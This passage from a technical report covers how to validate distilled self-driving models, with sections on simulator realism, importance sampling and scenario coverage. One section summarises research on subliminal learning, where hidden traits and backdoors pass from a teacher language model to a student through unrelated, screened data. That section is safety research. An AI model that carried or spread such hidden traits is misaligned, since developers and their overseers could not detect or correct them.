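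Those experiments covered only pruning and quantisation. *UniComp* (2026) included distilled language models and found that distillation preserved reliability less consistently than quantisation. One distilled model had the best fairness score in its comparison but was weak on safety. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) cites tests of distilled models for computer code, in which up to 62% of behaviour differed from the teacher's in ways that accuracy tests missed. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026), compressed language models passed the usual quality checks but invented steps while carrying out written operating procedures.

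The results from these models show that compression can seriously change a model's behaviour even when its average performance stays good, and that an engineer cannot predict from general principles which behaviour will change. None of these models drives a car, so their error rates cannot be applied to a robotaxi.

### Distilled driving models

*Distilling Multi-modal Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hegde, Yasarla et al., 2025) presents DiMA, a method for passing a language model's knowledge to a vision-based planner. It is meant to help the car handle rare events better without the computation needed to run the language model on the road. A planner could score highly on agreement with the language model and still be unsafe. If the language model cut in too sharply when overtaking, for example, the planner could learn to do the same.

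Afsharrad and colleagues distilled a planner with 8 billion parameters into one with 1.7 billion. They tested both on 5,119 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. The student's average path error was 0.373 metres and the teacher's was 0.355, a difference of 5%. The student's average collision rate was 0.138% and the teacher's was 0.101%. At the longest horizon, three seconds ahead, the collision rates correspond to about 18 frames for the student and 13 for the teacher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

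In one of the researchers' examples, the car has to turn. The teacher makes the turn, but the student drives almost straight on. Neither path hits anything, so the collision rate does not reflect the student's failure. The researchers also chose the best version of each model using the same frames on which they reported results, which tends to inflate scores slightly. Both models received a written list of nearby objects, so the test did not examine whether the student could detect them.

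A larger problem with results of this kind is that the usual nuScenes test is open-loop, meaning it compares a planned path with a recording, so the plan never affects what happens next. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports that a textbook method, which picks the best of a fixed lattice of paths, beat the planner of UniAD, a well-known learned system. The textbook method's path error was 0.735 metres, compared with 0.947 for UniAD, and its collision rate on a strict measure was 0.14%, compared with 0.53%.

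*BEVLM* (2026) reports that a distilled encoder cut one planner's path error from 0.82 to 0.74 metres, but warns that such tests are weak evidence about real driving, partly because the recorded car mostly goes straight. *DistillDrive* (2025) reports half the collision rate of SparseDrive, an earlier planner, on the same data. A safety case should give such results little weight. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) also points out that a path close to an expert's can be unsafe. For example, a half-metre error that is harmless on an empty road can be dangerous beside a cyclist.

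Closed-loop tests, where the student drives through the simulated scene, show more about what it keeps and loses. *OPTED* (2026) started with a student trained on human driving, then distilled a second style into it from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. The student kept part of its earlier steering style, and its speed changes were closer to human driving than the teacher's. A student's behaviour can therefore combine everything it has learned from, and tests of the teacher cover only one of those sources.

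*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) compares NVIDIA's teacher model with a version that plans paths without written reasoning. In closed-loop simulation, the reasoning model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA reports that the largest gains came in rare, dangerous scenes. By contrast, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, found that the benefits of adding language were most evident in common cases.

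Alpamayo-R1 is itself partly a student, because its language backbone learned from driving videos paired with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. A carmaker's student model would be one step further from DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for using a large reasoning AV model* (2026) recommends Alpamayo 1.5 for generating the explanations and paths that train smaller models, but gives no test results for a student.

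Waymo has published the best evidence that training with more computation produces better driving models. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. In closed-loop simulation, the number of failed scenarios fell steadily as training computation increased.

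Failures in that study included collisions, but also making much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the trend does not measure safety alone. The models also learned directly from driving data rather than from a teacher model, so the results support the idea that a large teacher is worth having but don't show how much of its advantage a student would keep. For the same training budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which is encouraging for running driving models on small computers.

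### Why average agreement is weak evidence

Rare hazards, such as the burning vehicle in the earlier example, barely affect a student's average agreement with its teacher. If they occur in 1 scene out of 100,000, a student that fails on every hazard but otherwise copies its teacher perfectly loses only 0.001 percentage points of agreement. A test of 100,000 random scenes has a 37% chance of containing no hazards, in which case the student scores 100%.

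Real students also differ from their teachers in harmless ways, such as braking slightly earlier. A student that agrees with its teacher in 99.9% of a million scenes disagrees in 1,000 of them. The score would be the same whether those 1,000 scenes included all ten hazards or none.

The training loss is also an average, so it has the same weakness. Even if failing in a hazard produced 1,000 times the loss of a typical error in an ordinary scene, hazards would contribute only about 1% of the total loss. Training on an ordinary mix of driving therefore does little to improve how the student handles hazards, and developers have to add more hazardous scenes.

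It also matters which model's failures the added scenes come from. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time. Its method makes a simplified copy of a planner, searches for scenes that make the copy fail, and then trains the original planner on them. Each planner improved most on the scenes generated against it. A library of scenes that are hard for the teacher may therefore miss scenes that are hard for the student.

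### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn too much, a problem that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their design. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats, for example, and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to the trait and train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They then ask the copy 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often it shows the teacher's preference.

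The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, and the student acquired this skill from data unrelated to the task. Backdoors, which change a model's behaviour when a trigger appears, could also pass to the student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model only scored the student's answers, but its preference still reached the student in 18 of 48 set-ups.

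Cloud and colleagues tied the effect to teacher and student starting as the same model. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that the effect does not always require this. For one kind of transfer, separately trained models passed on traits just as strongly, even when they shared only the way they split text into tokens.

These experiments used language models. There appears to be no published test of subliminal learning on a driving model, so it is unknown whether a habit such as passing too close to cyclists could spread this way. If a shared starting point matters, the risk should be higher for a student made by pruning its teacher than for one with a different architecture. A high agreement score would do little to rule out the risk. In Stanton and colleagues' image tests, agreement was 77% whether the student started from its teacher's initial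 parameters or from random ones, so average agreement may not reveal the effect of a shared starting point.

Filtering the training data is the obvious defence, but the number experiments show its limits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed more generally, in October 2026, that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A company that deletes every clip in which the teacher drives too close to a cyclist therefore still has to test the student near cyclists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that finds and blocks a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. Its tests used one language model, and the method assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, which would not be true of a driving fault that appears only in fog.

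### Which evidence carries over

Evidence of a fault in the teacher is a good reason to suspect the same fault in the student, but the teacher's good driving is a much weaker reason to trust the student, which may have learned the skill only partly or lost it in a later step.

| Evidence about the teacher | What it supports about the student | What the company must do with the student |
|---|---|---|
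| Review of the outputs used for training | The student had sound examples to learn from | Test for faults that the review could have missed |
| Known failures and gaps in the training data | The student may have the same faults | Test each one |
| Average scores and agreement | Distillation broadly worked | Repeat the driving tests in closed loop |
| Good results in rare scenes | The right response was available to learn | Repeat the tests for each type of scene |
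| A search for hard scenes | Some useful test cases | Run a new search against the student |
| Written explanations of decisions | Why the teacher's examples look as they do | Examine the student's own decisions |

The repeated tests have to use the final student, after any reinforcement learning, pruning and quantisation, running on the computer that will be in the car. Each new student has to go through the same tests, even if the teacher is unchanged.

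The teacher can still reduce this work. Hooker and colleagues found their difficult images by comparing two sets of networks, without needing the correct answers. A company could similarly run the teacher and student on millions of logged scenes, group their disagreements by type of scene, and have people examine those where a mistake could injure someone. This would find the turn that Afsharrad and colleagues' student missed, but not DiMA's trouble with overtaking, because the student and the language model failed at overtaking at almost the same rate. Finding faults that both models share requires a test with a different standard of correct driving.

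## Simulation as evidence

A collision is one such standard. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian, the test has found a failure, whether or not the teacher would have made the same mistake. Simulation also lets a company stage dangerous scenes without putting anyone at risk and repeat them for each new student. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) notes that a car would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres on real roads to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can require new evidence.

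A drawback of simulation is that its results depend on the simulator as well as the driving system. If the simulator is easier than real driving, some real failures never appear in it, and the resulting false confidence can put an unsafe car on the road. The opposite error, a false alarm, is less dangerous but wastes money because engineers look for faults the car doesn't have.

### From replay to generated scenes

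The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive. The new software receives the old sensor data, and engineers compare its decisions with what happened. This works well for checking whether the software detects a cyclist, but Waymo considers it insufficient for testing how the software drives because the recorded traffic cannot react. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and may pass through the simulated car.

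In closed-loop simulation, each action changes what the car's sensors detect next, so small errors can build up. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) rebuilt nuScenes scenes in 3D and ran three driving models on them. Along the recorded route, the models predicted motion about as accurately as they did with the original images. But when one model, UniAD, drove through the rebuilt scenes itself, its errors became much larger the further ahead it predicted.

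Companies also combine recordings with simulation. When a safety driver takes over from the software, nobody knows whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes "what if" simulations of such moments. Waymo counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects in 6.1 million miles of automated driving in 2019, and 29 of them happened only in simulation. More than half of the contacts counted therefore depend on how well the simulator predicted what would have happened.

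Crash reconstruction starts with a real collision. Engineers work out how everyone moved before the impact, then put the automated driver in place of one of the people involved.

All these methods need sensor data for views that no sensor recorded. One solution is to build a 3D model of a recorded scene and render it from a slightly different position. According to Waymo, the images break down if the simulated car strays too far from the original route. A generative world model avoids this problem by producing the missing views, or a whole new scene, from what it learned in training, but then there is no recording to compare the result with.

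### The generative simulators of Waymo and Wayve

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, an adaptation of Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data in the form that its cars' sensors would record.

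Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can specify the car's driving actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road layout, traffic lights and other road users. They can also use text prompts to change a scene or create a new one. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have recorded at the same place.

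Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road. If its fleet has never encountered a scene, the company has no lidar recording of its own to compare with the generated data. Engineers can investigate if the driving system handles the elephant badly, but handling it well is weaker evidence because a real elephant might produce different lidar data.

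Long simulations are also harder to keep stable. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) reports that Genie 3 kept a scene coherent for only a few minutes when it was released in 2025. Waymo has since built a more efficient variant of its own model for longer scenes, such as negotiating a narrow street, but its announcement gave no measurements of realism.

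The British company Wayve developed the GAIA series of world models. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates matching video for several cameras in British, American and German settings. The model can also take embeddings from a driving model as input. The simulator and the driving model then partly share an origin, a problem discussed in a later section.

Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025 for testing as well as for making training data. James (2025) reported in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that it has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and learned from ten times as much data. It can make a scene more dangerous or show it through the cameras of a different vehicle. The second feature could help a carmaker use one set of tests for several models of car.

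According to Wayve, early studies found that results in GAIA-3 closely matched real driving, and the share of synthetic tests that had to be rejected fell to a fifth of its previous level. How much this reduction matters depends on the original rejection rate, since a fall from 50% to 10% would still leave many bad tests. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government to validate models like GAIA-3 for safety evaluation.

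### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo's best-known simulation study used every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, except those outside the conditions in which Waymo's cars operated (Waymo, 2021). Claims Journal (2021) reported 72 crashes, 20 of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports simulations that put the Waymo driver in each role. The Waymo driver avoided every crash when it replaced the road user who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the one who had to respond. In the collisions it could neither avoid nor make less severe, another vehicle hit it from behind.

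The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because many fatal crashes start when someone runs a red light or drifts out of a lane, and a driver that obeys the rules prevents them. The 82% score came from a harder test, but a sober, attentive person might also have avoided many of these crashes, since police reported that many of the original drivers were impaired.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared the Waymo driver with NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive human, in the 16 cases where the simulated Waymo car needed an emergency manoeuvre. NIEON started each case at the speed and position that the Waymo driver had chosen, so the comparison measured only the emergency response.

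| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 cases could easily be due to chance. The injury results are stronger, because the Waymo driver reduced the risk more than NIEON did in every case. But the study used only crashes that human drivers had already had, so it could not reveal a crash that only an automated car would cause, such as one that follows from mistaking smoke for a solid wall.

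### Tests against a reference driver

Waymo uses the same reference driver in a much larger set of tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios that Waymo ran before it started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Of these scenarios, 48% involve pedestrians or cyclists and 52% involve other vehicles.

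Most of the sensor data came from a closed track, where test drivers acted out the conflict at a safe distance. Waymo's engineers then changed positions or speeds in simulation to make a collision likely. They generated the sensor data entirely by computer when a scene was too dangerous to stage or needed something the track lacked, such as light rail. The simulated car ran the same perception, prediction and planning software as the real one. The engineers also slowed each software module to its 95th-percentile running time on the road, so the simulated car would not react unrealistically fast.

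NIEON is a demanding benchmark because the simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then uses whichever result is best, while a real person has to choose in an instant. Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and required its automated driver to do at least as well as NIEON in each group, both at avoiding collisions and at avoiding those likely to cause serious injury. The automated driver met this requirement in all 35 groups.

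Kusano and colleagues also tested the simulator by running the same software through the tests about ten times. The share of scenarios in a group that ended in a collision usually changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. In an average group of about 370 scenarios, that is five or six collisions, so a smaller difference between two software releases could be noise.

For each launch, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios with the real car on a track. It checks that the simulated car has at least as many collisions as the real one, and that it is level with or ahead of the real car in most runs. Because the real car may hit something, Waymo uses only soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles.

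Waymo separately checked its test set for missing scenarios by reviewing 419 collisions that its simulator predicted after safety drivers had taken over on the road. The set had no equivalent for 106 of them, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the result shows that a test set based on crash data and expert analysis can omit many scenarios.

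The collision score can also be misleading. The previous release had passed close to pedestrians. A newer one braked earlier and harder for them, and the number of simulated collisions rose. Waymo's reviewers judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since it still met the targets. Their explanation is plausible, but it shows that people have to interpret even a numerical test.

Waymo still uses collision avoidance testing as one of its release criteria, but its simulators now depend more on generated data. The share of fully synthetic scenarios was already growing by 2022, and Kusano and colleagues warned that relying heavily on them requires validated sensor simulation. The repeated track runs therefore matter more now than when most of the data came from real sensors.

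### From simulated failures to a real failure rate

The 13,000 scenarios cannot produce a crash rate, because Waymo gave them no weights for how often each one happens on the road. A company that wants a rate could simulate ordinary traffic, but it would spend nearly all its computing budget on drives in which nothing happens. Importance sampling solves this by testing dangerous scenes more often than they occur and then correcting for the excess:

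Estimated failure rate = (1/N)·Σ_i F(x_i)·p(x_i)/q(x_i)

N is the number of simulated drives. F(x_i) is 1 if the car fails in drive x_i and 0 if it doesn't. Drive x_i has probability p(x_i) on the road and q(x_i) in the test, and its weight is the ratio p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Suppose a car meets a certain hazard once in 10,000 drives, and the company includes it in one of every 10 simulated drives. Each failure in that hazard then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If the car fails 50 times in 10,000 simulated drives, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 10,000, or five failures per million real drives. Without importance sampling, the company would need about 10 million simulated drives to see 50 failures.

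The 95% confidence interval is about 3.7 to 6.6 failures per million, but it accounts only for chance and is valid only if the company knows how common the hazard is. If the car actually meets the hazard once in 2,000 drives, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake.

The result also covers only the chosen hazard. The other 9,000 drives in the example were ordinary, and zero failures in them would rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,000. A company could have a precise estimate of how often its car fails around burning vehicles and still know little about the car's overall crash rate.

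*Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) gives the further condition that the test distribution has to include every situation in which a failure can occur. If the company never simulates a burning vehicle, for example, reweighting the results cannot account for failures involving one.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash at any given moment between one in a billion and one in a million, so even very large datasets give noisy estimates of how often crashes happen. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) requires the simulation to match both how road users behave and how often dangerous events happen. Its method adjusts the frequency of simulated human errors until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. *TeraSim* (2025) makes crashes more frequent in simulation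 while keeping the estimated crash rate unbiased, provided the underlying traffic is realistic.

### Zoox's choice of simulations

The robotaxi company Zoox has used a foundation model to decide which recorded drives to simulate again. In *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation*, Farid, Schleede and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 34 million parameters on 14 million ten-second clips of driving. They hid parts of each scene and trained the model to reconstruct them, much as a language model learns by predicting missing words.

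The model represents each clip as a list of 64 numbers, and similar situations get similar lists. A method called DICE uses these lists to sort clips into clusters, such as left turns with a pedestrian in the way or manoeuvres around double-parked cars. An added component is trained to predict how likely each clip is to end in a simulated collision. DICE draws clips from all clusters but takes more from the difficult ones.

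A test of DICE simulated all 800,000 clips in a validation set, which covered about 50,000 miles, and found 1,300 collisions. Choosing only the clips with the highest predicted difficulty found collisions fastest but missed 8% of the clusters entirely. DICE found collisions more slowly but covered every cluster well. With DICE, a company can also estimate the total number of collisions by scaling up the number found in each cluster according to how much of the cluster it tested.

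The 1,300 collisions amount to one every 38 miles, clearly more often than a Zoox car actually crashes. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that some were false alarms, partly because the simulated car had departed from the recorded drive. They used the count to tell whether a software change made driving better or worse. A simulator can be good enough for that even if its collision rate is wrong, as long as its errors affect both versions of the software about equally.

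The difficulty score is based on collisions of earlier software, so it can miss scenes that are hard only for a new student model. Including every cluster reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a cluster may contain many easy scenes and one hard one.

Cost is the reason not to simulate everything. In one hypothetical example, a developer simulates 500,000 miles to show that a violation happens less than once in 50,000 miles. At the prices used in the example, this costs about $23,000 for one service area. For four areas, the total is about $93,000 for every code change.

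### How to measure realism

All these results depend on the simulator being realistic in the ways that affect the test. A common measure for generated video, the Fréchet video distance, compares statistical features of generated and real clips. A simulator scores well when its video looks real, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models, points out that a visually perfect video may be physically impossible.

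Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, tested whether the visual quality of generated video predicts its usefulness. They gave driving commands to two open world models, Vista and Epona, for 400 clips, and used a separate model to identify the manoeuvre in each generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
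| Videos that followed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested period with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands better. This matters because if the driving system swerves into the next lane to avoid a child and the simulator shows the car still going straight, the resulting collision is the simulator's error. Even Epona stayed within half a lane's width for only about as long as an emergency stop takes at city speed. Neither model is a commercial simulator, so the numbers do not apply to those of Waymo or Wayve, though the same test could be used on them.

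Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem partly to training data. World models learn mostly from recordings of ordinary driving, in which people seldom swerve hard, so the models see few examples of what happens after an emergency manoeuvre. The researchers propose five levels of evidence. At the first level, the video only has to look plausible. At the second, the simulator must respond to the car's actions. At the third, it must have stated limits and reject scenes outside them. At the fourth, engineers must be able to tell the simulator's errors from the driving system's. At the fifth, good results in simulation must predict good results on the road.

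The simulated behaviour of human drivers also needs scrutiny. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that crash simulations often omit the last-moment braking or swerving of real drivers, which makes the simulated collisions too aggressive. A company that trains or tests its car on these simulations may prepare it for crashes unlike those on real roads.

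Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Direct comparison with real data was the most common check, used in 132 studies. Only 61 combined measures from different families, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour, and even combined measures do not show which differences change the result of a test. A simulated road can have the wrong shade of asphalt without affecting the driving system, while a small error in how wet paint reflects lidar might hide a lane marking.

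### What Waabi's 99.7% measures

Waabi, a Canadian self-driving truck company, has published a single number for simulator realism. Urtasun (2025) argues in *Simulator realism* that comparing overall statistics is not enough. A truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road but for different reasons, such as falsely detecting pedestrians in simulation and shredded tyres on the road.

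Waabi instead compares pairs. It records a real truck on the road, recreates the scene in its simulator, and lets the same software drive from the same starting point. It then measures how far the two paths diverge:

Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi's simulator, Waabi World, scored 99.7%. In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi's founder, Urtasun, explained that this means when a truck on the highway advances 30 metres, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. Waabi uses many thousands of excerpts, each about 20 seconds long because no simulator can reproduce real traffic for much longer.

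This is a better test than visual similarity because it measures the behaviour of the complete driving system. But how much a 0.3% error matters depends on how it grows. A truck at that speed covers 600 metres in 20 seconds, and 0.3% of that is 1.8 metres. An error of that size would usually be harmless along the road, but sideways it would put the truck halfway into the next lane.

The score is also an average, so it would still be 99.7% if 999 excerpts scored 99.8% and one scored zero. Urtasun's five examples, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%, are all routine highway manoeuvres such as changing lanes or letting other vehicles merge. A truck that holds a steady speed in its lane is easy to predict, so a high score in such cases is weak evidence of how accurate the simulator would be in a crash.

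Pairing real and simulated crashes is difficult because nobody can safely stage a real crash on a public highway. Waabi has a separate method for dangerous scenes, in which a real truck drives on a closed track while the simulator adds virtual road users to its sensor data. This method uses the truck's real brakes, tyres and computer, but it cannot show that a simulated pedestrian looks or moves like a real one.

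Jamie Shotton, Wayve's chief scientist, called 99.7% a strong result but told TTNews that its significance was unclear without technical details. A breakdown of the scores by type of scene, including the worst ones, would help more than a more precise overall score.

### The dispute over simulated evidence

Some safety researchers object to the growing role of generated data. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asks where the ground truth is when one AI system tests another. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, considers it hubris to use simulated data both to build world models and to validate them, and she expects this practice to cause deaths. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in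 safety-critical use.

Waabi answers such criticism with its realism score, and Urtasun wants every developer to publish one. Waymo told Axios that its world model has the highest realism so far by its internal benchmarks, and pointed to its low rate of serious crashes on the road. The crash record is relevant, but it is direct evidence about the driver, not the simulator. A company could have a good record because its simulator is accurate, or because road testing and cautious expansion caught problems the simulator missed.

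Waymo accepts that simulation is not enough, arguing in its August 2026 post that driverless miles are irreplaceable because they reveal new situations that simulations may miss. Waymo already predicts collisions per million miles before each release, and its fleet then drives millions of miles a week. If it published the predictions and results for a series of releases, outsiders could judge how well its simulator predicts minor collisions, though fatal ones would be too rare to compare. Whether that would satisfy a regulator depends on the legal rules for simulator credibility, which a later section covers.

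## How much of the road the tests cover

Even an accurate simulator tests only the scenes a company runs in it. To claim that a car is safe throughout its ODD, the company also has to show scenario coverage, meaning that its tests represent the situations the car can meet there. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody can list all of those, so in practice a company compares its tests with an incomplete list made by people or software.

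### From an ODD to a concrete test

An ODD such as "the streets of one city, by day and night, without snow" is too broad to test directly, so engineers break it down into scenarios, short sequences of traffic. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary words, and a logical scenario gives a range for each quantity. A concrete scenario, the only kind a simulator can run, picks one value from each range.

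| Level | Example: a car cutting in |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car in the next lane moves in front of the robotaxi |
| Logical | Robotaxi at 20–60 km/h, other car at 20–60 km/h, gap of 5–40 m, lane change lasting 2–6 s |
| Concrete | Robotaxi at 45 km/h, other car at 38 km/h, gap of 12 m, lane change lasting 3 s |

Engineers also sort scenarios by what the car has to handle. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a guide from a company that sells coverage software, explains the three kinds in a new UN regulation. A cut-in is nominal, or ordinary driving, if the gap is comfortable, and critical if the robotaxi has to act promptly to avoid a crash or make it less severe. In a failure scenario, a fault such as a dead sensor compromises the robotaxi's own ability to drive.

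The logical cut-in above has four quantities, so ten values for each give 10,000 concrete scenarios. Six more quantities, such as how wet the road is and how hard the other car brakes afterwards, bring the total to 10 billion. *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*, a presentation by Weber, Frerichs and Eberle from the carmaker Opel, gives a total of about 8 × 10²³ for one functional cut-in. At a million simulations a second, running them all would take about 25 billion years.

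Larger steps between values reduce the number of tests, but the step size is arbitrary. Tests at gaps of 10 and 15 metres would miss a fault that appears only at 12 metres.

In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) estimated that matching the test distance a developer would otherwise have to drive would take about ten times as many scenarios as the developer could feasibly simulate. Waymo's critic now grades tens of billions of simulated miles, so volume may no longer be the main obstacle for the largest companies, though they still have to choose what to simulate.

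### Where scenarios come from

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests combine several sources. According to Kusano and colleagues, engineers start with a formal vocabulary of road users, positions, manoeuvres, traffic controls and road features, and work through the combinations. They discard those outside the ODD and those that cannot cause a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that each turn right. They also consider factors that could make a scene harder, such as a steep slope, low sun or a hidden pedestrian.

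The engineers then compare this list with crash records. Police reports contain little detail about how everyone moved before the impact, and some types of crash often go unreported, so Waymo also uses dashcam footage and video from studies of everyday driving. Later, it adds conflicts that its own test cars encounter and that are missing from the list.

Random generation can produce combinations that no expert thought of, but many will be dull or unrealistic. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, a 2023 review, found that no automated method could generate everything that happens in the real world. The reviewers used expert knowledge to identify what was missing, which suggests that companies still need people to check the output.

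Foundation models can now search driving logs for events that match a description, or generate new scenes. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, presents two tools, Meteor and Genario, that use semantic reasoning and generative AI to find and fix rare failures. Such a model might produce a thousand variants of a burning lorry in an afternoon. The company would still need road data to know how often lorries burn, and would have no assurance that the model's scenes covered every other hazard.

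### Measures of coverage

The simplest measures count combinations of conditions. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, combine scenario categories, such as "cut-in", with tags, such as "lorry":

Coverage(n) = (1 / (n·|L|·|C|)) · Σ_L Σ_C min(n, N(L, C))

|L| is the number of tags, |C| the number of categories, and N(L, C) the number of scenarios in category C with tag L. The company chooses n, the number of examples it wants of each combination. Suppose it wants ten examples of each of four combinations and has 500, 40, 12 and 2. It gets full credit for three and 2/10 for the last, so coverage is 80%. The 500 examples of the commonest combination cannot make up for the shortage in the rarest.

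De Gelder and colleagues tried this on drone recordings of German motorways, extracting more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories. With 18 tags, coverage was 100% for n = 10. But the tags described only the vehicles and their movements, so this figure did not measure coverage of rain or darkness.

About 75% of the recorded time fell into at least one scenario. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise that to 100%. A company can therefore improve a coverage score by adding a category, without collecting new data or running new tests.

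Other metrics measure how fully the tests cover the range of each quantity, for example whether the cut-ins include gaps from 5 to 40 metres. De Gelder and colleagues note that full coverage is practical only if the company limits the number of quantities.

A third approach starts with what the car must be able to do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), by researchers at the self-driving truck company Torc, defines a behavioural competency as a behaviour in stated conditions with criteria for success, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. The paper gives an illustrative list of 21 competencies, including responding to a cut-in, and combines them with six layers of ODD description, from road geometry to digital information, to produce families of scenarios. Measuring competencies can reveal when a test didn't exercise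 the intended behaviour. If the other car turns off before it cuts in, for example, the scenario has run but the company has learned nothing about how the robotaxi responds to a cut-in.

None of these scores is a failure rate. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a company can reach 100% coverage by its chosen measure and still not know how likely the car is to crash. For that, it has to weight each category by exposure, meaning how often the car meets it:

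Overall failure rate = Σ_i (failure rate in category i) × (share of encounters in category i)

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) estimate exposure by counting how often each category occurs in driving data from the same ODD. A coverage score can also weight each category by its exposure. If a test suite covers 90 of 100 categories and the other ten make up 0.1% of encounters, its weighted coverage is 99.9%. That figure is useful for predicting minor collisions, but the ten untested categories may account for much of the risk of death.

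Counts of rare categories are also uncertain, so *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the real distribution as unknown and reports its mismatch with the tests as a range.

Zhao and colleagues show that dividing tests equally among categories of scene is sometimes better at finding faults than sampling traffic at random, and sometimes worse. Suppose a fault affects 1% of scenes in one of 100 categories, and the company can run 10,000 tests. Dividing them equally puts 100 tests in that category, which have a 63% chance of revealing the fault. A random sample would have only about a 1% chance if the category made up one encounter in 10,000, but would almost certainly find the fault if the category made up a fifth of encounters.

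### Estimating what nobody has seen

A company cannot list the scenario types it has never met, but it can estimate how often its cars will meet one. The method, called Good–Turing estimation after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types that appear exactly once:

Chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N

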